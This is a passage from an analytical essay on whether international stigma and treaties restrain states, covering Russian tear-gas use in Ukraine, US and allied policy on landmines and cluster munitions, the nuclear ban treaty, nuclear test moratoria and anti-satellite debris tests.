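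The OPCW has confirmed much less. In September 2024, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone and then something hitting the bottom of their trench. A soldier who went to look smelled something pungent, and his eyes watered for about five minutes. Ukrainian investigators collected a grenade and some soil and gave them to OPCW experts. Two laboratories working separately found CS, a common tear gas, in the grenade and the soil beside it (OPCW, 2024). The experts also checked witness accounts, digital files and the handling of the samples, but they did not say who had dropped the grenade. Two more reports in 2025 confirmed CS in samples from other incidents.

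The chemical weapons treaty allows police to use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare, so the line between legal and illegal use is less obvious than it is for sarin. A government whose army uses tear gas to help kill people can still present it as something its own police use on crowds.

In November 2026 the OPCW circulated a Ukrainian report that blamed Russian troops for the attack near Illinka. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found Ukraine had handled the evidence to OPCW standards, but the accusation remains Ukraine's own. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

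The claim about chloropicrin is more serious. This choking agent dates from the First World War, and the treaty lists it as a chemical that states must control. In its 2025 *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 110th session*, the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW says Ukraine's own laboratories found traces of chloropicrin in 2024, and that its presence is hard to prove because it evaporates and breaks down quickly. In its three reports, the OPCW confirms only CS.

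Western governments have made stronger accusations against Russia than the OPCW has. In May 2024 the US State Department said Russia had used chloropicrin as well as tear gas. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said Russian use of chemical weapons had become widespread, and also mentioned chloropicrin. These governments have better access to secret information than the OPCW, but outsiders cannot check most of it, and the governments support Ukraine.

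Russia denies using banned chemicals and accuses Ukraine of doing so. In July 2026 it told the OPCW that Ukrainian forces had used chloropicrin twice that year, according to a report on the Russian state broadcaster's website (Алешин, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*). Each government evidently thinks such an accusation will damage the other.

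If Ukraine and the Western services are right about the pattern, Russia uses gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches and into the open, where drones or artillery kill them. The utility argument doesn't cover this use, in which gas makes other weapons more effective, as it did for American troops in Vietnam. Devereaux deliberately left non-lethal agents out of his essay, so this doesn't contradict him directly. But the front in Ukraine has often moved slowly, and many soldiers told the Kyiv Independent that they had only poor Soviet-era masks or left their masks behind. A large modern army can evidently end up in conditions where gas is useful.

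The same soldiers feared bombs, artillery and drones more than gas. Ukraine's figures suggest that gas seldom injures anyone seriously by itself. By September 2025, Ukraine had counted about 10,950 cases of gas use, and 2,862 soldiers had sought medical care, or roughly one for every four cases.

In November 2024 the OPCW published a photograph of the full factory stamp on the grenade from Illinka. Russian troops may have started hiding the origin of their grenades after that, though the evidence comes from Ukraine. Its 2025 submission described a grenade of the same type with most of the stamp removed, but two grenades are too few to show a change of policy.

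Russia's use of chemical agents may also have slowed. Ukraine's count rose by more than 600 cases a month between November 2024 and September 2025, but by only about 200 a month over the following 14 months. Foreign pressure may be one reason, but Ukraine may also have changed how it records cases, or Russia may prefer more effective weapons. The public figures aren't detailed enough to tell these explanations apart.

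Russia has faced some penalties. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on its chemical defence troops, their commander and several companies and research centres. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of tear gas and toxic chemicals in the war. The same week, Russia failed for the fourth year running to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council, receiving 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian agency report *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (UNN, 2026). Poland and Estonia won the seats.

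Russia's election losses are weak evidence that it was penalized for using gas. The first was in 2023, before the sharp rise in reported attacks and a year before the OPCW confirmed any CS. Many governments probably voted against Russia because of the invasion as a whole. Russia keeps standing for the council, so it presumably values a seat, but not enough to give up a tactic that its commanders find useful. Sanctions on a few officers and institutes add little to those Russia already faces for the war.

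None of these sources reports that Russia has used nerve agents at the front, although Britain blames Russia for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with one in 2018. Poor Ukrainian masks would make a nerve agent more dangerous, so the utility argument does not fully explain this restraint. Russia's own troops are often close by, which gives it one military reason for caution. In March 2022 President Joe Biden said NATO would respond if Russia used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and that the response would depend on the nature of the use. Russian leaders could reasonably expect a much harsher reaction to a nerve agent than to tear gas, partly because it would kill more people and they could not pass it off as police equipment.

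## Can a ban change states that refuse to join it?

The United States, Russia and China accepted the ban on chemical weapons but never joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 or the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. Many fail to go off and lie on the ground like mines. The campaigners behind the two treaties expected the stigma to restrain states that didn't join as well, and campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the treaties as models.

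### Treaties made without the great powers

In the mid-1990s governments tried to limit mines through a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 1996 they agreed to restrict mines but not to ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to write a complete ban on antipersonnel mines outside the UN and sign it within about a year. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for South Korea, another for the antipersonnel mines it packs with anti-tank mines, and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused and adopted the treaty without the United States.

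Norway used the same method for cluster munitions after Israel scattered about four million submunitions over southern Lebanon in 2006. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted the convention in Dublin.

Leaving out unwilling states made both treaties stricter but kept the largest arsenals outside them. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) argues that the great powers' opposition helped because it gave smaller governments a chance to lead, and campaigners praised the leaders more than they shamed the laggards. This explains why so many states joined earlier than Finnemore and Sikkink's cascade model would predict, but not why a great power that stayed out would change its conduct.

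In *Norms without the Great Powers* (2015), an article on the mine ban, the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty can change what counts as acceptable conduct even for powerful states that haven't joined, because they deal constantly with members who judge them by its standard. On this view, compliance by non-members is the real test of the ban, and the United States is the hardest important case.

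The cluster munition convention legally requires members to try to discourage outsiders from using the weapon. But the same article lets members' troops fight alongside an ally that might use it. America's allies wanted that clause, and it removes the punishment that would probably have hurt the United States most, a refusal to cooperate.

### American landmines

Bower's case looks strong. Congress stopped exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, the United States deployed them in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991 and has used only one since, in Afghanistan in 2002. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, adds that it stopped producing them and paid more than any other country for humanitarian mine clearance. This is close to what the treaty requires, except that the United States kept a stockpile of about three million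 mines.

American policy was much less steady than American conduct.

| Year and president | Main rule on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1996, Clinton | No mines without self-destruct devices, except in Korea and for training |
| 1998, Clinton | No use outside Korea after 2003; join the treaty by 2006 if alternatives exist |
| 2004, George W. Bush | Do not join; self-destructing mines allowed anywhere |
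| 2014, Obama | No production, and no use outside Korea |
| 2020, Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere, on a commander's decision |
| 2022, Biden | No use outside Korea; aim to join eventually |
| 2025, Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere, on a commander's decision |

The Bush administration gave its commanders permission to use self-destructing mines in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the commanders didn't use any. If they held back because of the treaty, stigma influenced commanders whose own government had rejected the ban. But they may have had no use for mines, since American troops in those wars patrolled among civilians and were often hit by explosives themselves.

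Evidence from before the treaty also suggests that the United States had little need for mines. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces laid about 118,000 mines, roughly a quarter of them antipersonnel. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that it had found no evidence in military records that the mines had killed Iraqi soldiers or hindered their movements. Some American commanders had avoided using them for fear of trapping or injuring their own troops.

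Anti-tank mines are a useful comparison because the treaty doesn't ban them. If stigma explains why the United States stopped using antipersonnel mines, the country should have kept using anti-tank mines. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, before some appeared in Iran in March 2026, the last known American use of anti-tank mines scattered from the air or by artillery was also in the Gulf War. Both kinds of mine apparently went unused for the same 35 years, which suggests that low need was the main reason. The comparison is imperfect because American dispensers often hold both kinds, so a commander who wanted to avoid antipersonnel mines might have left the whole dispenser behind.

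The mines in Iran are a further test. According to CBS News, the investigative group Bellingcat identified American anti-tank mines in photographs, which CBS could not verify. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon for an explanation. The Inquirer found no sign of antipersonnel mines. If American crews had removed them from the dispensers while policy allowed their use, that would be good evidence of stigma. But a visitor escorted by Iranian officials saw only four mines near Shiraz, too few to show that they did. A standard air force dispenser holds 72 anti-tank mines and 22 antipersonnel ones, so four mines picked at random from a full dispenser would all be anti-tank about a third of the time (0.766⁴ ≈ 0.34).

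Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, now renamed the US Department of War, set the policy behind that permission in a memorandum of 2 December 2025. *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (2025) says mines help outnumbered troops slow and channel an enemy. It tells the military to keep all its working mines and plan for their use "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Commanders had little reason to want mines for counter-insurgency, but they might have more reason in a war against a large army.

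Even this memorandum keeps a limit that every president since Clinton has accepted in some form. American mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that disables them if they don't, which is stricter than the law requires of the United States. Campaigners can fairly claim some credit, since few people in the Pentagon worried about old mines before the campaign began. The rule also helps the army, which expects to advance over its own minefields.

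Korea was the one place where American planners expected to need mines, and Obama and Biden both kept an exception for it. In 2014 the White House said it was looking for a way to join the treaty while meeting its commitments to South Korea (DoD News, 2014). The Stimson Center points out that the mines in the demilitarised zone now belong to South Korea and don't prevent the United States from joining. So the exception may have done more to preserve the option of using mines in Korea later than to protect existing minefields.

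### American cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are better evidence of stigma because the United States clearly found them useful. American and British forces scattered nearly two million submunitions in Iraq in 2003. The last use researchers have firmly attributed to the United States was a missile strike in Yemen in December 2009, a year after the convention opened for signature. The strike killed dozens of civilians, and the US government did not publicly acknowledge it.

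Less than three weeks after the Dublin conference ended, Robert Gates, the secretary of defence, signed a policy that defended cluster munitions as legitimate and useful. But from the end of 2018, it allowed American forces to use only those that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. Congress applied the same limit to exports. The timing strongly suggests that the ban had some influence on the policy, although the military had its own reasons to dislike duds, which had killed American soldiers in 1991.

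Stigma worked partly by changing what the army bought. To meet the deadline, the army developed a substitute, a rocket warhead that sprays tungsten fragments over an area and leaves no submunitions behind. So if the United States needed cluster munitions less by the late 2010s, stigma was part of the reason.

In 2017 the Pentagon dropped the 2018 deadline because it had too few replacements for its older shells, and it cited the danger of war with North Korea. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, according to Handicap International's German-language *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a summary of the campaigners' yearly survey. Russia cast the only other vote against. The survey found no evidence of new American production but did find signs that the United States plans it. It also mentions unverified reports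 that Israel, the United States or both used cluster munitions in Iran.

### Russia and China

Russia has done almost everything the two treaties forbid. It has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since the first days of the full-scale invasion, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists Russia and Myanmar as non-members that used antipersonnel mines extensively. The stigma seems to have affected only what Russia says. In July 2023 President Putin said that Russia had plenty of cluster munitions but had not yet used them, although investigators had already documented Russian use many times. He evidently still saw some advantage in making Russian use look like a response to provocation.

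China's record on mines looks better. It says it stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in the 1990s, it has cleared minefields on its border with Vietnam, and it votes for the annual UN resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty. But it has not joined the treaty and keeps a stockpile of several million mines. It hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows whether it would refrain from using mines in one. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) lists China among the countries where there was recent evidence of cluster munition production.

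If the treaties themselves restrained outsiders, the three powers should have behaved more alike, since all three faced the same bans. Military need explains the differences fairly well. Russia was fighting a large land war, China was at peace, and the United States mostly fought enemies against whom it had better weapons. But need doesn't explain why the United States set itself a 1 per cent limit and Russia did not. The conditional view can, because most of America's allies had joined the convention and American campaigners could lobby Congress, whereas Russia had few friends among the convention's members and was suppressing its critics at home.

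### How Britain changed sides

Britain joined the cluster munition ban after trying to weaken it. In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), Petrova describes how Britain went from "spoiler" to "champion". Entrapment means holding a government to principles it has already professed, and enticement means offering it credit for living up to them.

Britain had largely created the trap itself. It had been proud of its part in the mine ban, and in November 2006 the press obtained a letter in which Hilary Benn, the international development secretary, asked colleagues how they could condemn landmines and still defend cluster munitions. In March 2007 the government gave up its older types but kept two that it considered acceptable, including an artillery shell filled with M85 submunitions, which have a self-destruct device. Around 2 per cent of M85s had failed in tests, but researchers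 who examined strike sites in Lebanon, where Israel had fired them, found that about 10 per cent had failed. The government had defended the shell as reliable, so it now had to either dispute the findings or find a new argument.

During the Dublin conference in May 2008, several retired British commanders publicly called for a ban on cluster munitions. The defence ministry still wanted to keep its weapons, but on 28 May Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled it and announced that Britain would support a ban covering all its cluster munitions. The other governments reached agreement that day. Britain finished destroying its stock, nearly 39 million submunitions, in 2013.

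This is one of the better cases for decisive stigma. The ministry had used the artillery shell in Iraq five years earlier and opposed giving it up. Nobody threatened Britain, and it received no aid or guarantee in return for signing. But Britain did obtain the clause that let it keep fighting beside the United States, which removed the largest material drawback of signing. It also expected to buy shells containing a few large, sensor-guided submunitions, which the convention permits. Britain therefore gave up a weapon of moderate value and expected to replace it, as the conditional view predicts.

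The British case is a less clear test of whether foreign pressure can succeed where domestic critics have failed. Benn, the commanders and campaigners had all been pressing the government at home, and the government made its final decision when Britain's European allies were close to agreeing without it. Either the domestic critics or the allies might have failed alone. Britain also wanted a reputation as a humanitarian leader, and a government without that ambition would be harder to entice.

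### Manufacturers and investors

Private firms may care about their reputation even when governments don't. In 1997 Human Rights Watch published a list of 47 American companies that had supplied parts for antipersonnel mines, and 17 promised to stop. Most sold general-purpose electronics and had little to lose by promising.

After 2008, campaigners turned to investors. Belgium had already banned investment in cluster munition makers, and about ten other countries later did the same. Norway's sovereign wealth fund sold its shares in Textron, the last American manufacturer. In May 2016 the Obama administration blocked a transfer of Textron's cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia, which had used them in Yemen. That August, Textron said it would stop making them because the political climate made it hard to get export approval.

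Stigma was probably decisive in ending Textron's foreign sales of cluster munitions, because Saudi Arabia still wanted them. But the Pentagon had not budgeted for new ones since 2007. If it had been placing large orders, Textron would have had a good reason to put up with the criticism.

The United States placed its next order abroad. Handicap International reports that in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions and deliver them to the United States. The Intercept, an American news site, identified the manufacturer as Tomer, which the Israeli government owns, so private investors have no shares in it to sell.

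### Weapons for Ukraine

The war in Ukraine raised the value of both weapons. In March 2022 Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, said that cluster munitions had no place on the battlefield. Her office later amended the transcript to limit her statement to attacks on civilians. In July 2023 President Biden sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary artillery shells. He called the decision very difficult.

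The United States treated cluster munitions as an unusual weapon when it sent them to Ukraine, which had been asking for them for months. Biden had to waive a limit on exporting those with a failure rate above 1 per cent. His officials said the shells they were choosing failed no more than 2.35 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for Russia's. Ukraine promised not to fire them into cities and to record where they fell. Britain, Canada and Spain objected to the transfer, but none of them penalised the United States. The shipments crossed Germany, although it belongs to the convention banning these weapons.

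So the stigma seems to have delayed the export by several months and added some conditions. An example with invented numbers shows how that fits with years of earlier restraint. Suppose a state exports cluster munitions only when the benefit exceeds the combined disadvantages, which are 2 for material and 4 for social. In peacetime the benefit is 5, so the state doesn't export, though it would without the stigma. When an ally runs out of shells, the benefit rises to 10 and the state exports.

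The United States also sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines in November 2024, after Russia began attacking with small groups of infantry on foot. Abramson notes that Washington called the shipments a "limited exception" to its ban on transfers. Ukraine belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its members to acquire such mines, so it broke the treaty by accepting them. The treaty did not bind the United States. In July 2025 Ukraine told the other members that it was suspending the treaty. They replied that the treaty doesn't allow members to suspend it, or to withdraw while at war.

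Transfers of cluster munitions have not stopped. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine, according to Handicap International. Private firms from Turkey, the United States and Bulgaria would handle the delivery, even though Bulgaria belongs to the convention, which bars its members from helping anyone transfer the weapon.

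Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch reports no confirmed use by any member since governments adopted the convention banning these weapons. Members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, which held 179 million submunitions. That is real disarmament, but states that expected to need cluster munitions were less likely to join, so the record doesn't show whether a member at war would have complied.

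### Members that left

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munition convention, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had no stockpile, but its government said the country could not risk ruling out a useful weapon when Russia was using it freely. No other member has left, but Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined.

Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have all left the Mine Ban Treaty. In March 2025, ministers from Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving, saying that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armies needed freedom of choice. In April, Finland announced that it also planned to leave. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, in January 2026 for Finland and in February for Poland. Abramson calls this the largest number of departures from any humanitarian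 disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines.

The departure of five of the 166 members matters because a treaty is hardest to keep for members that want the forbidden weapon, and most of the other 161 have no hostile army on their border. Of the six NATO countries with a land border with Russia, only Norway has stayed.

Finland is the most informative case. It delayed joining the mine ban until 2012 because its army considered mines important for defending a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia. It then destroyed about a million of them. This looks like a real concession to the opinion of other European governments, made when Finns thought war unlikely. Stigma was probably strong enough to bring Finland into the ban in 2012, but by 2025 the threat had grown and Finland decided to leave, as realists would expect.

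The American transfers may also have made leaving the treaties easier, since it is hard to call a weapon disgraceful while the alliance's leading member is sending it to Ukraine. Lithuania's vote came a year after the first American cluster munitions arrived, and the ministers' statement came four months after the decision to send mines. But Russia's invasion is the obvious common cause of the transfers and the withdrawals, and Finland and the Baltic states had enough reason to reconsider without American encouragement.

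Members meeting in Geneva in December 2025 expressed "regret" at the departures. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, had already warned that the exits would reduce the stigma and make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use mines. The departing governments still treated the norm as important, since they gave the required six months' notice, explained themselves at length and promised to protect civilians. Those promises will probably remain untested unless these governments use mines in a war.

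Recent casualty figures are not enough to determine whether Eide was right. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and attributes this to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But the first of these exits took effect only in the last days of that year. The rise also includes casualties from other unexploded ordnance, and the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes it mainly to Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty.

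### The nuclear ban treaty

In July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which applies the same method to a weapon its owners consider vital. It bans possessing, using, threatening to use or stationing nuclear weapons, and helping others to do any of these. It came into force in January 2021, and by late September 2025 it had 74 members and 95 signatories. None of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

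Supporters never expected the nuclear powers to sign soon. They hoped the treaty would first make nuclear weapons harder to justify in allied countries and harder to finance. Sweden's experience shows how much US allies stand to lose by joining. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet then reported that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned that signing would damage military cooperation. An official inquiry advised against joining, the government decided in 2019 not to sign, and Sweden entered NATO in 2024.

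Australia's Labor Party promised in 2018 to sign the treaty when in government, subject to conditions. It took office in 2022 and has not signed. Germany and Norway attended the first two meetings of the treaty's members as observers but stayed away from the third, in March 2025. The treaty made politicians in all these countries argue about nuclear weapons, but none of the countries has left the protection of the American arsenal, and the war in Ukraine has made that protection look more valuable.

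Banks and pension funds have moved a little further. In January 2018 the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapon producers, partly because of changes in international opinion. The campaign groups PAX and ICAN counted 338 financial institutions investing in such companies in 2021 and 260 in early 2025. But those 260 institutions held shares and bonds worth about $514 billion, more than the total a year earlier, and other investors can buy what one fund sells.

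Divestment also has little power over firms that depend on government contracts. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion a year, mostly from its country's defence ministry, and owes $5 billion. If stigma raised its interest rate by 0.2 percentage points, it would pay an extra $10 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of its revenue. It could probably pass that cost on to the government in its next contract.

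The nuclear-armed states have openly resisted the treaty. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they never intended to join, and in 2020 the United States sent members a letter urging them to withdraw. The letter suggests that American officials expected the treaty to cause some trouble, most likely among allies. The treaty has not led these states to reduce their arsenals. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 180 warheads to 260 in 2021. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to at least 600 in 2025. The world total fell over the same period, but only because the United States and Russia were dismantling warheads they had already retired. The last treaty limiting those two countries' deployed weapons expired in February 2026.

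The campaign may have had more influence on what governments say about nuclear use. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, Russia and China, declared that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Campaigners claim some credit for the wording. But India, Indonesia and China had their own reasons to want Russia to stop its threats, and the G20 leaders did not object to countries having the weapons.

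## Has outside pressure stopped weapons tests and deployments?

Mines and nuclear warheads can sit in storage for decades, so it may take years to learn whether a campaign against them has worked. The effects of a campaign against weapons tests can be seen sooner. A large explosion shakes the ground or leaves fallout, so other countries can tell when it happened and usually who was responsible. Governments also test repeatedly, which lets historians compare what a government did before and after a wave of protest. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

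The timing of a halt can still be misleading. Governments test weapons in series, and a government that has just finished a series loses little by announcing a halt. To know whether critics stopped the testing, researchers have to find out which planned tests the government cancelled.

### Fallout and the move underground

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The blast was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Over the next few years scientists found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in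 bone.

Eisenhower had wanted to destroy the taboo on using nuclear weapons, but he made some concessions on testing them. In 1958 he told advisers that in many ways the new thermonuclear weapons were not "as powerful as is world opinion today". That autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began an informal moratorium on testing that lasted almost three years. Some of Eisenhower's weapons officials opposed it, which suggests that stopping was a real sacrifice. But all three governments had hurried to finish their tests first. The United States conducted 77 tests in 1958, more than in any earlier year.

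The moratorium ended as soon as Soviet leaders wanted to test again. They resumed on 1 September 1961, the day a conference of non-aligned countries opened in Belgrade. On 27 October the UN General Assembly appealed to them not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, and they exploded it three days later. The United States had already resumed underground tests, and it resumed atmospheric tests in 1962.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 lasted much longer. The same three governments agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' campaign, credits the treaty to protests over health and the environment. The governments also wanted calmer relations after the Cuban missile crisis, and President Kennedy hoped the treaty would make it harder for other countries, especially China, to develop the bomb.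 A complete ban failed because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three.

Fallout explains better than strategic motives why the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground. Both superpowers moved their tests below ground and conducted roughly two-thirds of all their tests after the treaty. Kennedy won over his generals partly by promising them a vigorous underground programme. The mass protests faded once the fallout did, although the explosions continued, so most protesters had apparently objected more to the fallout than to the weapons.

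So the change was in testing, and it affected where governments tested more than how much. Public pressure was probably decisive, but it is less clear that stigma was. Parents who feared strontium in their children's milk would have objected just as strongly if it had come from a factory, so their objection counts as a material cost by the definition used here. Nehru's complaint that the nuclear powers were poisoning people who had no say was closer to stigma.

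France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere over Polynesia until 1974, then moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice and New Zealand sent a frigate into the test zone. China continued atmospheric testing until 1980. Both countries could test underground instead, as the conditional view would predict, and France gave up very little weapons development by doing so.

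### The neutron bomb

In June 1977 the Washington Post reported that an American budget request contained money for a neutron warhead. The idea came from Samuel Cohen, the RAND physicist who had failed to interest officials in unusual nuclear weapons for Vietnam. A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that releases an unusually large share of its energy as neutrons, which can pass through armour and kill tank crews, while its blast damages a smaller area. American planners wanted it to stop a Soviet tank attack on West Germany, where the larger warheads already in place would have destroyed many of the towns they were supposed to defend.

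The neutron bomb quickly became notorious as a weapon that would kill people and spare property. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called it a perversion of thought, the Soviet Union campaigned against it, and there were large protests in the Netherlands. President Jimmy Carter did not want to produce the warhead unless European allies agreed to take it. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, would agree only if another country on the continent also agreed.

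On 7 April 1978 Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb, against the advice of his secretaries of state and defence. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, also wanted to go ahead. He later recalled that Carter dreaded being remembered as the president who introduced bombs that kill people but leave buildings intact.

Physical harm can't explain this outcry, because the warheads that NATO kept would have killed more civilians. But there was a serious material objection that a president might use a less destructive weapon sooner, and Europeans lived on the likely battlefield. Soviet criticism was also largely insincere, since the weapon was meant to stop Soviet tanks. Still, Brzezinski describes Carter's reasons in terms of disgrace, and all three senior advisers would have gone ahead, so stigma was probably decisive for the deferral.

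The deferral delayed US production of the weapon, but not for long. Carter ordered production of some components that October, and President Ronald Reagan ordered complete warheads in 1981. The United States stored them at home and never deployed them in Europe, so the most lasting effect of the outcry was to keep the weapon out of Europe. The outcry may also have left West Germany with weapons that were more destructive, a result few protesters probably wanted.

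### France returns to the Pacific

By the early 1990s nuclear tests were becoming rare. Protesters in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had conducted most of its tests, forced it to cancel several in 1989, and the test site there closed in 1991. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium on testing that year. France followed in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a moratorium that October.

In June 1995 the new French president, Jacques Chirac, ended the country's pause in nuclear testing. He announced that France would conduct up to eight underground tests in Polynesia by May 1996 and then sign a complete test ban. The tests were meant to confirm that a new submarine warhead worked, check older warheads and supply data for computer simulations that could replace testing.

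The reaction to France's tests was much broader than in the 1970s. Consumers in Australia, New Zealand, Japan and northern Europe boycotted French wine. Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors. After the first test, on 5 September, rioters burned part of Tahiti's airport. In November ten of France's fourteen partners in the European Union voted for a UN resolution deploring nuclear tests, and Chirac cancelled a summit with Italy. These critics were friends whose goodwill France valued, the kind that Terman and Voeten find most persuasive. Most French people also opposed the tests.

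Chirac went ahead with six of the planned nuclear tests. On 29 January 1996, two days after the sixth, he announced that France had ended testing for good, saying the country had what it needed.

He may have been telling the truth, since he had said "up to" eight from the beginning. But pressure could easily have prevented the last tests even though it failed to prevent the first, because each test normally teaches designers less than the one before. Suppose the eight tests are worth 20, 15, 11, 9, 7, 6, 4 and 3 to the government, and each costs 2 to carry out. Without stigma, the government conducts all eight. If stigma reduces the value of each test by 3, the seventh is worth only 1, which is less than it costs, so the government stops after the sixth.

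Stigma clearly wasn't decisive for the test series as a whole. It may have been for the last one or two tests, but nobody can tell without knowing what French scientists still hoped to learn from them. The protests may also have influenced France's position on future testing. In August 1995, two months into the protests, France announced that it would support a ban on all nuclear explosions, including the very small ones it had previously wanted to permit. The United States took the same position a day later, so French leaders were also responding to the negotiations. France later dismantled its Pacific test site, which it did not need to do to end a boycott.

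### China signs the test ban

China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to stop testing. It tested in May 1995, days after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and again in August. Japan suspended grant aid in response. China tested twice more in 1996 and declared a moratorium after the test of 29 July. On 24 September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids all nuclear explosions.

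Johnston argues that diplomats respond to praise and contempt from their peers, and that China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty for the sake of its image, even though doing so hurt its security. China had conducted 45 known tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China had less data for simulations, and its designers still wanted to make warheads smaller. No government had offered it a large reward for signing or threatened serious punishment for refusing. During the negotiations, it dropped demands that left it isolated, such as an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions. Chinese specialists told Johnston that the country could not oppose the international trend without damaging its reputation as a responsible power.

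The alternative explanation is that China stopped once it had what it needed. It probably used its last tests to finish a compact warhead for a new generation of missiles. It had averaged about 1.4 tests a year over 32 years, so a halt meant giving up only a few tests in the near future. The treaty would make it harder for the United States to turn its technical lead into new kinds of warheads, and for India to develop any warheads. China also won a concession on inspections, which need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

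India faced the same audience in Geneva but blocked agreement on the treaty because it wanted to keep the option of testing. Supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly instead, which IPPNW calls an unusual end to such a negotiation. India's refusal to sign suggests that isolation alone is not enough to make a government sign. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed. Both announced moratoria after the Security Council condemned them and the United States and Japan imposed sanctions, but by then both had demonstrated that they had nuclear weapons.

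Concern for its image was quite likely decisive in China's decision to sign the treaty, since China could have ended its programme quietly and, like India, refused to sign, which would have kept its options open. The reason it stopped testing is less clear. China finished its test series first, even though this lost it some Japanese aid, so criticism does not seem to have shortened the series. Both China's words and its testing changed, but the evidence doesn't show whether it stopped testing because of stigma or because the series was complete.

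China has never ratified the treaty, but it tries to get credit for its restraint. *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, presents the 30-year moratorium as a sign that the country is reliable and responsible.

### Satellites and debris

On 11 January 2007 a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite. American intelligence had watched earlier attempts that missed, but US officials had decided not to warn China against trying again. This time the fragments were visible to everyone who tracked satellites. The United States, Japan, Australia and several European governments protested, and China took 12 days to confirm the test.

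Three other states' records since then suggest that the protests had a limited effect.

| Test | Approximate altitude | Trackable fragments | How long most of them lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 | Decades |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | Fewer than 200 | Weeks or months |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | A few hundred | Weeks or months |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 | A few years |

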